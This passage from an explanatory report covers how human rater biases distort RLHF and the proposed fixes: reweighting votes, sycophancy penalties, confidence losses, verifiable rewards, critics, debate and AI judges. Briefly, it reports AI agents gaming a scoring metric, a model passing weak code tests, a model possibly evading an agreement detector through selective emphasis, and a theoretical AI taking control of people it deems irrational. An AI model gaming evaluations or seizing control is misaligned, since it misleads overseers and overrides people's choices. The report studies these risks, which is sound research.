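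The network also planned imperfectly, which cancelled much of the benefit. For simulated people with a systematic bias but no random noise, an exact planner that ignored the bias earned 88–99%, more than either learning method. But the exact planner earned as little as 9% when people's choices were noisy. Real raters are both biased and noisy, so neither approach is obviously good enough.

An experiment supports the idea that people's false beliefs affect their feedback even when their goals stay the same. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang asked 211 participants, mostly students, to help plan routes for a character called Elfie, who had to reach a cookie without falling down a hole. Participants were randomly assigned to be told either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery near the edges. Those who thought it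 was slippery favoured routes further from the edges, whether they were comparing routes, correcting them or interrupting them. A system built on the assumption that everyone knew the true conditions might wrongly infer that these participants preferred longer routes.

Participants' estimates of the risk explained part of the effect. The rest may have occurred because people were partly following what they took to be instructions. The finding still suggests that changing the form of feedback won't remove an error that comes from a false belief.

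Errors can even help an observer who understands them to work out what a person wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers merging into traffic. Drivers who planned well ahead behaved in much the same way however much they cared about speed. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed tried to overtake by leaving the road, while those who cared less merged normally, so their behaviour revealed more about their preferences. There were four possible preferences, so an observer who was guessing would give the right one a probability of 25%. The reported results imply that this probability stayed at about 25% after the observer watched the far-sighted drivers, but rose to about 50% after watching the most short-sighted ones.

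These gains require a roughly correct model of the error. Chan and colleagues found that treating biased people as merely noisy could produce worse inferences than ignoring their behaviour altogether. Knowing the type of bias, even without knowing its strength, often led to better inferences. All the people in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers knew the simulated people's biases.

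If 85% of raters choose the wrong one of two answers to a certain kind of question, reversing every vote on those questions would make 85% of the labels correct. But a developer has to know which questions these are, because reversing votes on other questions would turn correct labels into wrong ones.

### Giving suspect votes less weight

Discounting a doubtful vote is less risky than reversing it. The Bradley-Terry formula can include a number for how reliable a rater is:

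P(A preferred to B) = σ(β · (r(A) − r(B)))

This number, β, is called the rationality parameter. It is different from the optimisation pressure η, which some papers also write as β. When β is zero, the formula gives each answer an equal chance of being picked. A higher β means the rater picks the higher-scoring answer more consistently. Developers usually use the same β for every comparison.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β. An AI judge estimates the probability D that the answer the rater chose reflects a cognitive bias. The weight is then:

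β = σ(k · (θ − D))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k controls how sharply β falls as D passes θ. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.40 and k was 30, so a choice with a D of 0.3 has a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 has a β of 0.05.

How much lower β must be depends on how many raters make the mistake. Suppose three vote for the biased answer and one for the correct answer. Let d be the correct answer's score minus the biased answer's score, β_c the weight of the correct vote, and β_b the weight of each biased vote. Training the reward model minimises this loss:

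L(d) = −log σ(β_c · d) − 3 · log σ(−β_b · d)

Its slope where the two answers have equal scores is:

L′(0) = (3 · β_b − β_c) / 2

The loss curve is bowl-shaped, so its lowest point is at a positive d only if this slope is negative. The correct answer therefore scores higher only if:

β_c > 3 · β_b

With five biased votes for each correct one, the correct vote needs more than five times the weight.

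This explains why no fixed β can help. If all four votes have the same weight, the biased answer wins, and changing that weight only widens or narrows the gap between the scores. A β based only on how misleading the question is also gives all four votes the same weight, so it has the same flaw. Horter and colleagues tested this on a small set of questions. The model answered correctly 9.9% of the time when β was fixed, 9.4% when it depended only on the question, and 54.6% when it depended on the chosen answer.

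The larger experiment used tests of 29 biases from Malberg and colleagues' collection. Horter and colleagues turned each test into a choice between the least and most biased options and simulated the raters' votes. They trained a reward model on these votes and used it to train Mistral 7B. Before this training, Mistral 7B chose the least biased option 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels for each correct label | Accuracy with fixed β | Accuracy with adjusted β |
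|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Adjusting β clearly prevented the collapse that the biased labels caused. It also improved a second model, Qwen3-8B, from 45.8% before tuning to 60.0%, and did not significantly change Mistral's score on TruthfulQA. The untuned models are a weak baseline, though, because guessing between two options would give about 50%.

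Most of the improvement seems to have come from the judge. On separate validation questions, it correctly identified the more biased option 82.2% of the time, almost the same as the trained model's accuracy with evenly split labels. Adding more biased votes only made the model worse. Horter and colleagues didn't compare their method with training directly on the judge's choices, which might have done better in this test. Real votes would also carry information about tone, clarity and usefulness, though, which could justify keeping them.

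Success depended heavily on whether the judge could recognise each bias. The rank correlation between the judge's accuracy on a bias and the model's improvement was 0.84. Compared with training with fixed β, the model improved by more than 80 percentage points on the 21 biases where the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point on the four where the judge was less than 55% accurate. The overall figure of 67.6% therefore combines near-complete success on most biases with failure on others.

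The biased answer can still win even if the judge ranks the answers correctly. When biased votes outnumber correct ones three to one, the correct answer can win only if each biased vote has a β below one third, because β cannot exceed 1. With the settings above, the judge has to give the biased answer a D of more than about 0.42. If it gives the biased answer 0.3 and the correct answer 0.1, the ranking is right, but the biased answer's D is too low for the correct answer to win.

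Horter and colleagues argue that the method tolerates a noisy judge. When they added noise until the judge's accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, the average benefit to the weights still slightly exceeded the average damage. But they didn't retrain the model with the noisy weights, and so small a margin is weak evidence that correct votes would have the threefold advantage they need.

The method also needs some correct answers in advance. The judge got some biases backwards, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find and reverse these mistakes. They also chose k and θ by checking results against known answers. A developer could do this for a bias that psychologists have studied, but not for one that nobody has noticed.

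### Penalising agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward after training the reward model. On prompts where the user expresses a false belief, they subtract a penalty from every response that endorses it:

corrected reward = r(y) − λ · A(y)

Here A(y) is 1 if response y agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. They prove that the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is:

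λ = max{0, (1/η) · log(m_agree / m_correct)}

The terms m_agree and m_correct are the average weights, exp(η · r), of the base model's agreeing and correcting responses. If raters prefer agreement by three to one and each kind of response has a single score, λ is ln 3, or about 1.1. A base model that endorses the false belief 30% of the time would still do so at the same rate after training.

The penalty therefore prevents amplification but doesn't remove sycophancy that was already there. Of all the ways to prevent amplification, it changes the result of ordinary RLHF the least. That can be a drawback if some false responses are unusually persuasive. In the earlier example with one very high-scoring wrong answer in 100, a penalty of about 1.7 at η = 2 brings the error rate from 93% back to 30%. But because the penalty lowers the score of every agreeing response by the same amount, the persuasive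 answer makes up more than 99% of the remaining errors, compared with 1% before training.

To apply the penalty, a developer has to know whether the user's belief is false and whether each response endorses it. If the developer also applied the penalty to true beliefs, the model would learn to contradict users who were right. To detect agreement, Shapira and colleagues suggest using an AI judge, a small trained classifier or a probe of the model's internal activity. They warn that it can be hard to distinguish neutrality from soft endorsement, and that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. For example, it could support a false belief through selective emphasis without explicitly agreeing with the user.

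Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection, but they haven't tested their own minimal penalty in training. The penalty also can't correct a shared error when the user expresses no opinion, because that would require detecting the wrong answer itself.

### Letting a model keep its own answer

A capable model may already know that a label is wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied whether training could preserve that knowledge. They used a small model as a stand-in for a fallible human supervisor. After learning a task from correct answers, it labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and a larger model trained on those labels. They measured how much of the larger model's potential advantage survived:

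performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students usually did better than their supervisors, but they also copied some of the mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore added a confidence loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answer. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) gives the full loss, which in words is:

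loss = (1 − γ) × penalty for differing from the label + γ × penalty for differing from the model's own preferred answer

The weight γ starts at zero and rises during training. If the model gives A the higher probability but the label says B, minimising the loss on that example alone pulls the model's probability for A towards γ, so its answer stays A if γ is above one half. If the label gives B a probability of only 80%, a γ above 0.375 is enough. A wrong label is therefore less likely to change the model's answer when the label is uncertain. In real training, other examples also affect the outcome.

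The confidence loss raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% on 22 language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The method slightly reduced performance for smaller students, which had less of an advantage over their supervisors.

Results were much worse on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer. Ordinary training on the small model's labels recovered only about 10% of the gap, and the confidence loss produced its large gains on the other language tasks. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, further training often raised its accuracy at first and then lowered it as the student learned the supervisor's errors.

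A model may copy human errors more readily than a smaller model's errors. Burns and colleagues point out that language models learn a lot about what people think and say, but don't specifically learn to imitate smaller models. A model could therefore recognise a familiar human misconception in the labels and learn to repeat it. The confidence loss also reinforces the model's existing predictions. If pretraining has taught it the intuitive answer to the Linda problem, greater confidence will make that answer harder to correct.

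Later work has found both smaller and larger gains. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports only a slight improvement from the confidence loss with GPT-2 models on harmlessness data. The researchers gave the confidence term a weight of 0.2 to keep training stable, which may have been too low to overcome firm labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives theoretical support to the general idea that more confident students learn better from weak labels.

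Other researchers have focused on which errors the student inherits. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors and data with systematic biases, and proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes learning when to trust the supervisor, citing evidence that confidently wrong labels can seriously disrupt training when new data differ from the old. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine how useful it is, because students absorb some kinds of error more readily than others. Errors that follow an easily learned pattern are therefore a bigger concern than the same number of random errors.

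The largest reported gain came from AI agents that searched for better training methods. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days recovering 23% of the gap on a chat task with small Qwen models. Claude agents then recovered 97% in five days. Anthropic says the agents exploited the scoring in ways it hadn't anticipated, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. The result shows that weak labels can be enough to recover most of the gap on a task with a reliable score to optimise, but it isn't good evidence that the methods would work on real human errors.

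### Who decides that a preference is a mistake

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's explicit feedback risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence of correcting for the conjunction fallacy, because the right answer there follows from logic, whatever anyone prefers.

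The defence is weaker for choices that depend on values. Detecting most of the biases in Malberg and colleagues' collection requires comparing answers to two versions of a question, so Horter and colleagues had to treat the least biased option as correct. This could discount the vote of someone who simply wants to avoid a loss.

People also disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles similar to those used to test for the certainty effect. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Whether someone judges a choice to be biased therefore depends partly on who they are and how the issue was presented to them.

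Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more serious danger for AI systems that act on people's behalf. A system that treats a person as irrational can often expect to satisfy that person's supposed preferences better by taking control. Their model places no value on a person's right to make their own decisions, so nothing in it counts against taking control.

Whether to correct a rater's judgment depends largely on what the developer asked the rater to do. A rater asked to pick the more accurate answer presumably wants the model to be accurate, so correcting an error serves that aim. But if the developer asks which of two investment plans the rater prefers, the answer is a preference, and discounting it replaces the rater's attitude to risk with the developer's.

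A fairer procedure would show raters why their choice might be mistaken and let them change it. A change is good evidence that the original choice was an error, but raters may also stand by a mistake, as most of Tversky and Kahneman's students did when they preferred the invalid argument about Linda. A developer can reasonably overrule raters when a proof or measurement shows they are wrong. Otherwise, a preference they keep after hearing the objection should probably retain its full weight.

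These decisions matter more when the judge is an AI, because how one model classifies bias can affect millions of comparisons. If the judge wrongly labels caution as irrational, it will discount cautious choices from every rater. Developers should keep the original votes alongside the adjusted weights so others can check which preferences the judge discounted.

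## Replacing opinion with checks: proofs, measurements, experts and critics

To correct raters' votes, a developer needs an independent way to check which votes are wrong. If such a check exists, training on it directly is often simpler than correcting the votes. For example, a program can check a proof, and a ruler can show which of two lines is longer. For questions without such a check, developers can give raters better grounds for their choice, such as an expert's knowledge, a written critique or a debate between two models.

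### Rewards from proofs and tests

A verifiable reward is a training reward that a program computes by running a check. In its simplest form:

r(y) = 1 if answer y passes the check, and 0 if it fails

Suppose a developer trains a model to prove theorems. The model writes several attempts at a proof, and a proof checker checks whether every line in each attempt follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. Attempts that pass get a reward of 1, and training makes similar attempts more likely. The reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the theorem, so a correct proof of something that 99% of people would deny gets the same reward as a correct proof of something obvious.

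According to the formula for the effect of training, a reliable check that scores passing answers one point above failing ones multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^η. In the earlier worked example, training on raters' choices at η = 3 raised the error rate from 30% to 92%. Training on a reliable check instead lowers it from 30% to about 2%. Even a model that starts with the right answer only 1% of the time reaches 99.6% at η = 10.

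A verifiable reward removes the penalty for disagreeing with people, but training can't reward a right answer that the model never produces. If the model produces it once in 1,000 attempts on average, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of including it. A model that has read a popular misconception many times may give the right answer much less often than that.

A check also catches only the errors it tests for. A program could ask a model for the probability that Linda is a bank teller and the probability that she is a feminist bank teller, then reject the answers if the second is higher. This would catch the conjunction fallacy even if nobody knew Linda's real job. But a model could pass by answering 50% to both, which is a poor estimate. Tests of computer code have the same weakness, as in the earlier experiment where a model learned to write programs that passed two simple tests and failed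 others.

### What happened in Go

The best-known early demonstration came from the board game Go, where the rules decide who has won. DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play the move at about one in 10,000, but its search through possible continuations favoured it, and AlphaGo won the game. If DeepMind had rewarded AlphaGo for moves that experts approved of, it would probably have learned not to play that move.

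AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, used no human games. It started with random moves and learned only from wins and losses against itself. After three days, it beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. DeepMind also trained a similar network to predict experts' moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse, so agreement with experts was a poor measure of skill at this level. But few other tasks give such a clear result after every attempt or let a program make millions of attempts so easily.

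### Surprising results in mathematics

In mathematics, a claim can be very hard to find but very easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that move points in space according to polynomial formulas. It holds that such a function can be reversed by another polynomial function if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, which means the function never folds or crushes the space around any point. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* traces the conjecture to 1884 and notes that several mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, produced proofs with subtle errors.

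In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample he had found with the AI model Claude Fable 5. It has three coordinates:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, that checking the counterexample takes two short calculations. The first is to compute the Jacobian determinant, in which everything cancels except the number −2. The second is to confirm that the function sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0).

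For the second point, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first coordinate is then −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4, and the other two are zero. Three different points therefore map to the same place, so the map has no inverse. This makes the conjecture false in three dimensions and in every higher dimension, though the two-dimensional case is still open.

Finding the function was much harder. Its determinant could have had up to 1,299 other terms, and all of them had to vanish. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to succeed. But once Alpöge posted the formula, readers didn't need to trust him or the model. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement. Versions for Lean, another proof checker, appeared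 the same day.

Another result is a better example of a correct answer that experts didn't expect. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any fixed positive ε. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, states that "perhaps most experts" had believed the conjecture, and Noga Alon calls the answer surprising. Scientific American reports that experts had tried harder to prove the conjecture than to disprove it.

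In the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so nobody could have noticed the effect by drawing points and counting. The proof is a long argument from number theory that people can't confirm with two quick calculations, but nine mathematicians worked through it and accepted a conclusion that most of their field had thought false. A rater who saw only the statement "Erdős was wrong" would have had good reason to mark it down, whereas experts who can follow a proof don't have to rely on what seems plausible.

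Both discoveries came from finished models, so they are evidence about checking surprising answers but little evidence about which part of the models' training made the discoveries possible. A check also rewards only correctness, so developers who want models to explain their results clearly will probably still need people to judge the explanations. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), Akhil Mathew, who suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, said of the counterexample that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" about why it works.

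### Whether human judgement sets a ceiling

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a general lesson from such systems in a 2025 essay. They argue that language models mostly learn from "human prejudgement", in which an expert judges an action before anyone has seen its effects. In a passage quoted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the system can't discover better strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They would base rewards on what happens after the system acts.

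People can still provide rewards of that kind. Someone who has eaten a cake is a better judge of the recipe than someone who has only read it. Similarly, in the daycare example described earlier, a model rewarded for matching the recorded outcome would learn that lateness increased after the fines, even if every rater had predicted that it would fall.

Calling the ceiling "impenetrable" seems too strong for feedback training in general. Raters can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written, and training on many votes removes their random mistakes, so a model can do better than any single rater. The ceiling is much firmer for good answers that most raters see and reject, as they might have rejected AlphaGo's move 37.

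The main objection to relying on checks is that most questions can't be checked. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, contrast problems such as Go and mathematics, where a computer can easily establish the right answer, with tasks such as business strategy and product design, which they think are more common in practice. Some of those tasks have measurable outcomes, but a company training a model can't wait five years to find out whether a strategy worked before updating the model, and even then it wouldn't know what the alternative would have achieved.

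Some "verifiable" rewards also depend on human opinion. A program that checks a model's answers against an answer key is only as accurate as the key, which people usually wrote. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of ImageNet's validation labels were wrong. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) reports a recheck of 100 labels describing how research papers had collected their data. The labels had already passed a quality check, but 26% were wrong, often because annotators had mistaken human-written annotations for model-generated ones. The sample was small and the recheck relied partly on outputs from GPT-4.1 mini, so 26% is not a good estimate for answer keys in general.

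A wrong answer key does about as much damage as a biased group of raters. It gives the wrong answer one point more than the right one, and raters who prefer the error by three to one produce a gap of about 1.1 points. If the person who wrote the key made the error because most people make it, the developer has in effect trained the model on a rater's opinion while believing it was a fact. Proof checkers avoid this problem because they test the argument itself, but somebody still has to translate the question into formal language, and a mistake there would make the model prove the wrong thing.

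### Measuring what is in a picture

Measurement can verify answers about most visual illusions, much as a proof checker does for proofs. A program can count the pixels between the ends of each Müller-Lyer line, so nobody has to judge which one looks longer. A developer who generates the figures with software doesn't need to measure them, because the software already has the lengths.

In the 2026 competition mentioned earlier, Zha and colleagues changed each picture to make the true comparison easier for the model to see, because the rules didn't allow them to have a program measure the answer. For some colour illusions, they cut a narrow strip from each side of the image and placed the strips next to each other on plain grey. To compare two circles, they removed the surroundings, mirrored one half of the picture and laid it over the other, so that any difference in size would appear as a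 ring. Where a line passed behind a bar, they drew a dashed extension across the bar.

They tested the method with Claude Opus 4.6 on the competition's 630 images and on a sample of 63 images whose answers people had checked.

| Method | Sample of 63 images | Full test |
|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to the image and a simple prompt | 77.8% | 56.7% |
| With reference lines and highlighted targets | 87.3% | 73.1% |
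| With prompts about the illusion and a vote over repeated answers | 98.4% | 90.5% |

Without help, the model scored 62.75% on the sample. No whole number of correct answers out of 63 pictures gives that score, but 32 out of 51 does, so the comparison may not cover the same images. Zha and colleagues describe the image changes as the core of the method, but on the full test, better image changes added about 16 points, while the prompts and voting together added about 17.

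The final method still scored lower on altered illusions (82.4%), where recalling the famous answer doesn't help, than on original ones (98.6%). It left most of the Müller-Lyer figures, which made up 120 of the 630 images, unchanged because image changes hadn't improved accuracy. Instead, it used a prompt instructing the model to ignore the shapes at the ends of the lines and to answer "not equal" only if the difference was "truly dramatic". That prompt encourages the textbook answer and would be bad advice for a figure with a small but real difference, whereas a pixel count would work the same way whether or not the lines were equal.

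Pixel counts answer questions about the image itself, but people often want to know about the objects in it. In a photograph:

height in the image = constant × real height / distance from the camera

If two posts are each 100 pixels tall in a photograph, but one is 10 metres from the camera and the other is 20, the farther post is twice as tall. A viewer who allows for distance and calls it taller is right, while a model trained on pixel counts would call the posts equal. To measure the posts from the photograph, the developer would also need their distances. Similarly, to work out the shade of the paint on Adelson's checkerboard from pixel values, the developer would need to know the lighting. If the question is which post looks taller, neither pixel counts nor real heights can settle it, and the developer has to ask people.

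Developers also have to decide how exact the answer should be. Someone checking an image file would count two colours as different even if they differed by the smallest possible step, but someone choosing curtains would count them as the same. A measurement gives the size of the difference, but not whether it matters to the user.

### Experts and written critiques

When no program can check an answer, a developer can hire expert raters. This can work well when the experts have an argument to examine and plenty of time, as with the unit distance proof. But expertise gives less protection when people answer quickly. In studies by Tversky and Kahneman, doctoral students in decision science and practising physicians made the conjunction error about as often as novices. Experts can also share beliefs that outsiders don't have, as with their confidence in Erdős's conjecture.

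Another option is to have a model point out possible faults to the rater. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4-based model called CriticGPT to write critiques of code. To get code with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. The contractors then rated several critiques of the same code, which was easier because they knew which bugs the critiques should have found. The researchers trained CriticGPT on these ratings.

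CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did when reviewing code for the first time. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each example. For bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's output, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", which is direct evidence of blind spots in real feedback training.

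CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its critique could delete the false claims. Working with the model, they wrote more complete critiques than people working alone and invented fewer problems than the model alone. The test on natural bugs included only bugs that a rater had already noticed, so its results need some caution. The inserted bugs are better evidence about faults people miss, though a person had thought of each of those too.

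More recent evidence from peer review is similar but less precise. In a survey described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), some respondents said AI reviews of conference papers had flagged technical mistakes that human reviewers missed. Others complained that the AI reviews misread papers or contained factual errors.

A critique can also create a shared error. In a study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a paper and scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four people in each group, the narrower spread could be chance. But if the critique did bring the scores closer together, an error in it would affect all four. Giving raters different critiques, or asking for a score before they read one, would reduce that risk.

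### Critiques of critiques

Judging a critique may also be too hard for a rater. Wen, Lou and colleagues propose adding further layers of critique, on the theory that judging a critique is easier than writing one. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Some answered directly, some after reading two people's solutions, and some after also reading two critiques of those solutions. Accuracy on mathematics was 66.3%, 82.5% and 90.6%, respectively.

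The later participants benefited from more people's work, so they should be compared with a vote that takes similar effort. On mathematics, a majority vote over five direct answers scored 81.8%, below the later participants' 90.6%. This advantage matters because voting can't fix errors that the voters share. On English reading, however, the second layer scored 60.9%, almost the same as the 60.8% from a vote over ordinary critiques.

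They also tried the method with harder questions and critiques from AI models. On mathematics, people were right 43.8% of the time alone, 68.8% after reading solutions from the larger of two Qwen models, and 70.3% after also reading its critiques. Most of the gain came from reading the solutions, and a further layer of critique lowered accuracy to 65.6%. The questions were difficult, but the researchers didn't choose them for having tempting wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether critiques correct mistaken intuitions as well as they make up for a lack of skill.

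### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose. Debate is often compared with consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can overcome what judges already believe.

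They chose ten scientific and technological topics that many people know little about, and recruited participants so that about half began with a false general belief about their topic. One topic is an especially good example of a counterintuitive truth, that astronomers have captured images of a black hole. It is natural to think this impossible because no light can escape from one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

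| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy with one model | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one human judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, confidence-weighted vote of human judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate and from weighted voting were statistically significant, and they would also matter for training. For a base model that errs 30% of the time on a question, training at η = 3 would raise the error rate to about 55% if 41.3% of raters chose the right answer, and lower it to about 15% if 57.6% did. These rater percentages are averages over many questions, though, and some of those questions probably still had a wrong majority after the debate.

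The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing and, judging by the percentages, probably had only about 90 people. If they were mostly guessing and scored low at first by chance, guessing again would have brought them back to around 50% even without the debate. The final score of 57.6% is modestly higher than that.

The answer key is also open to argument. No specialists checked the statements, and the researchers marked as true the claim that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". A participant who doesn't think printed tissue counts as an organ could reasonably disagree and lose marks for it.

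Judges who were more confident after the debate were more often right. Keeping only judgements with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but discarded almost three quarters of the data. Developers could filter votes by confidence, as long as they first tested the filter on the kind of question they cared about. It would work poorly on the bat-and-ball problem, for example, because most people feel sure, wrongly, that the ball costs 10 cents.

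Debate has done less well against open consultation, in which a person asks a question and the model gives its best answer. This is closer to ordinary use than consultancy experiments, where the model often has to argue for a wrong answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which more structured forms of help gave human judges no overall advantage over open consultation, partly because the model was already accurate and there was little room to improve. The comparison is less reassuring for questions where the model has learned the same error as the judge, since open consultation would then confirm the error.

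Some researchers want guarantees rather than average results. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a conversation as a series of checks. Its guarantees depend on limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If a false claim had, for example, a 40% chance of passing each check and the checks were independent, it would pass five in a row only about 1% of the time. This calculation fails if the person makes the same mistake at every check, as someone would who believes that a conjunction can be more probable than its parts.

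### AI raters

Developers often use models as raters because models are cheap and don't get tired. But a model that has learned a common misconception from human text may reward other models for repeating it. Sharma and colleagues found something similar in a reward model, which scored false responses above corrections with explanations on many of the hardest misconceptions.

Text also goes out of date. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes an exchange with Claude a couple of days after a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared. Asked whether mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true, Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample. That had been right until that week, so the error came from outdated text rather than a human bias. A model rating answers with the same outdated knowledge would probably mark down a correct one for contradicting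 everything it had read, unless it checked the counterexample's formula. An AI rater could do that check in seconds, which suggests giving such raters a proof checker or a calculator wherever the question allows it.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably than human ones. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no starting belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. When they instructed the judges to hold a false general belief, accuracy fell after the debate from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model told to hold a belief may just be role-playing, so these figures probably overstate how hard it would be to correct an error a model had learned in training.

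Panels of seven AI judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and discussed the case, those in the minority tended to give way to the majority, and they abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Discussion did raise the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed different models and personas, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Different models' errors apparently overlap less than those of identical copies. But models trained on much the same web text will still share some misconceptions, which a mixed panel can't remove.

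*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) addresses training more directly by examining whether debate helps a weaker AI judge produce better reward labels than it would from seeing only the answer. It also cites research on four kinds of oversight, in which debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in ability, but every method became less successful as the overseen model grew stronger.

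Raters seem to prefer familiar text, and training models on their choices makes the models write more predictably. A related worry is that this training may also make models prefer predictable text when they act as judges, so that each generation of models would reward the next for being conventional. Nik Khah and Bahreini (September 2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* with two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had versions from successive training stages write short stories and judge pairs of stories from the other family.

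Training made the models' stories more predictable. Measured with an outside model, they were 7–9% less surprising per word fragment than the base model's for OLMo-2, and 24–25% less for Zephyr. Nearly all of that change came with supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. When the researchers asked the models which of two stories was better, no trained model's preference for the more predictable story grew by more than one percentage point in the main estimates, though the data are compatible with growth of up to about five points for the pairs that differed most.

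OLMo-2's base model already slightly preferred predictable stories, while Zephyr's didn't. So if AI raters favour familiar text, as other studies of finished models have found, preference training may not be the main source of that bias. The experiment used small models of seven billion parameters and only ten story prompts. Every pair mixed stories from different training stages, which makes the direction of any preference hard to interpret. Stories also have no correct answer, and a judge that is indifferent to predictable prose could still reject a surprising fact.

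Training did strengthen other habits. Judges became more influenced by story length in most comparisons, and by story order when asked about creativity. When asked which text was more "creative", both base models usually chose a real story over the same words in random order, but none of the trained models did so reliably. One Zephyr version chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Every version passed the same test when asked which text was "better". A judge told to value originality may therefore reward nonsense, so a developer who wants AI raters to reward correct but unusual answers should test the exact wording of the question on examples with known answers.

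## Finding the correct minority answer among human reports

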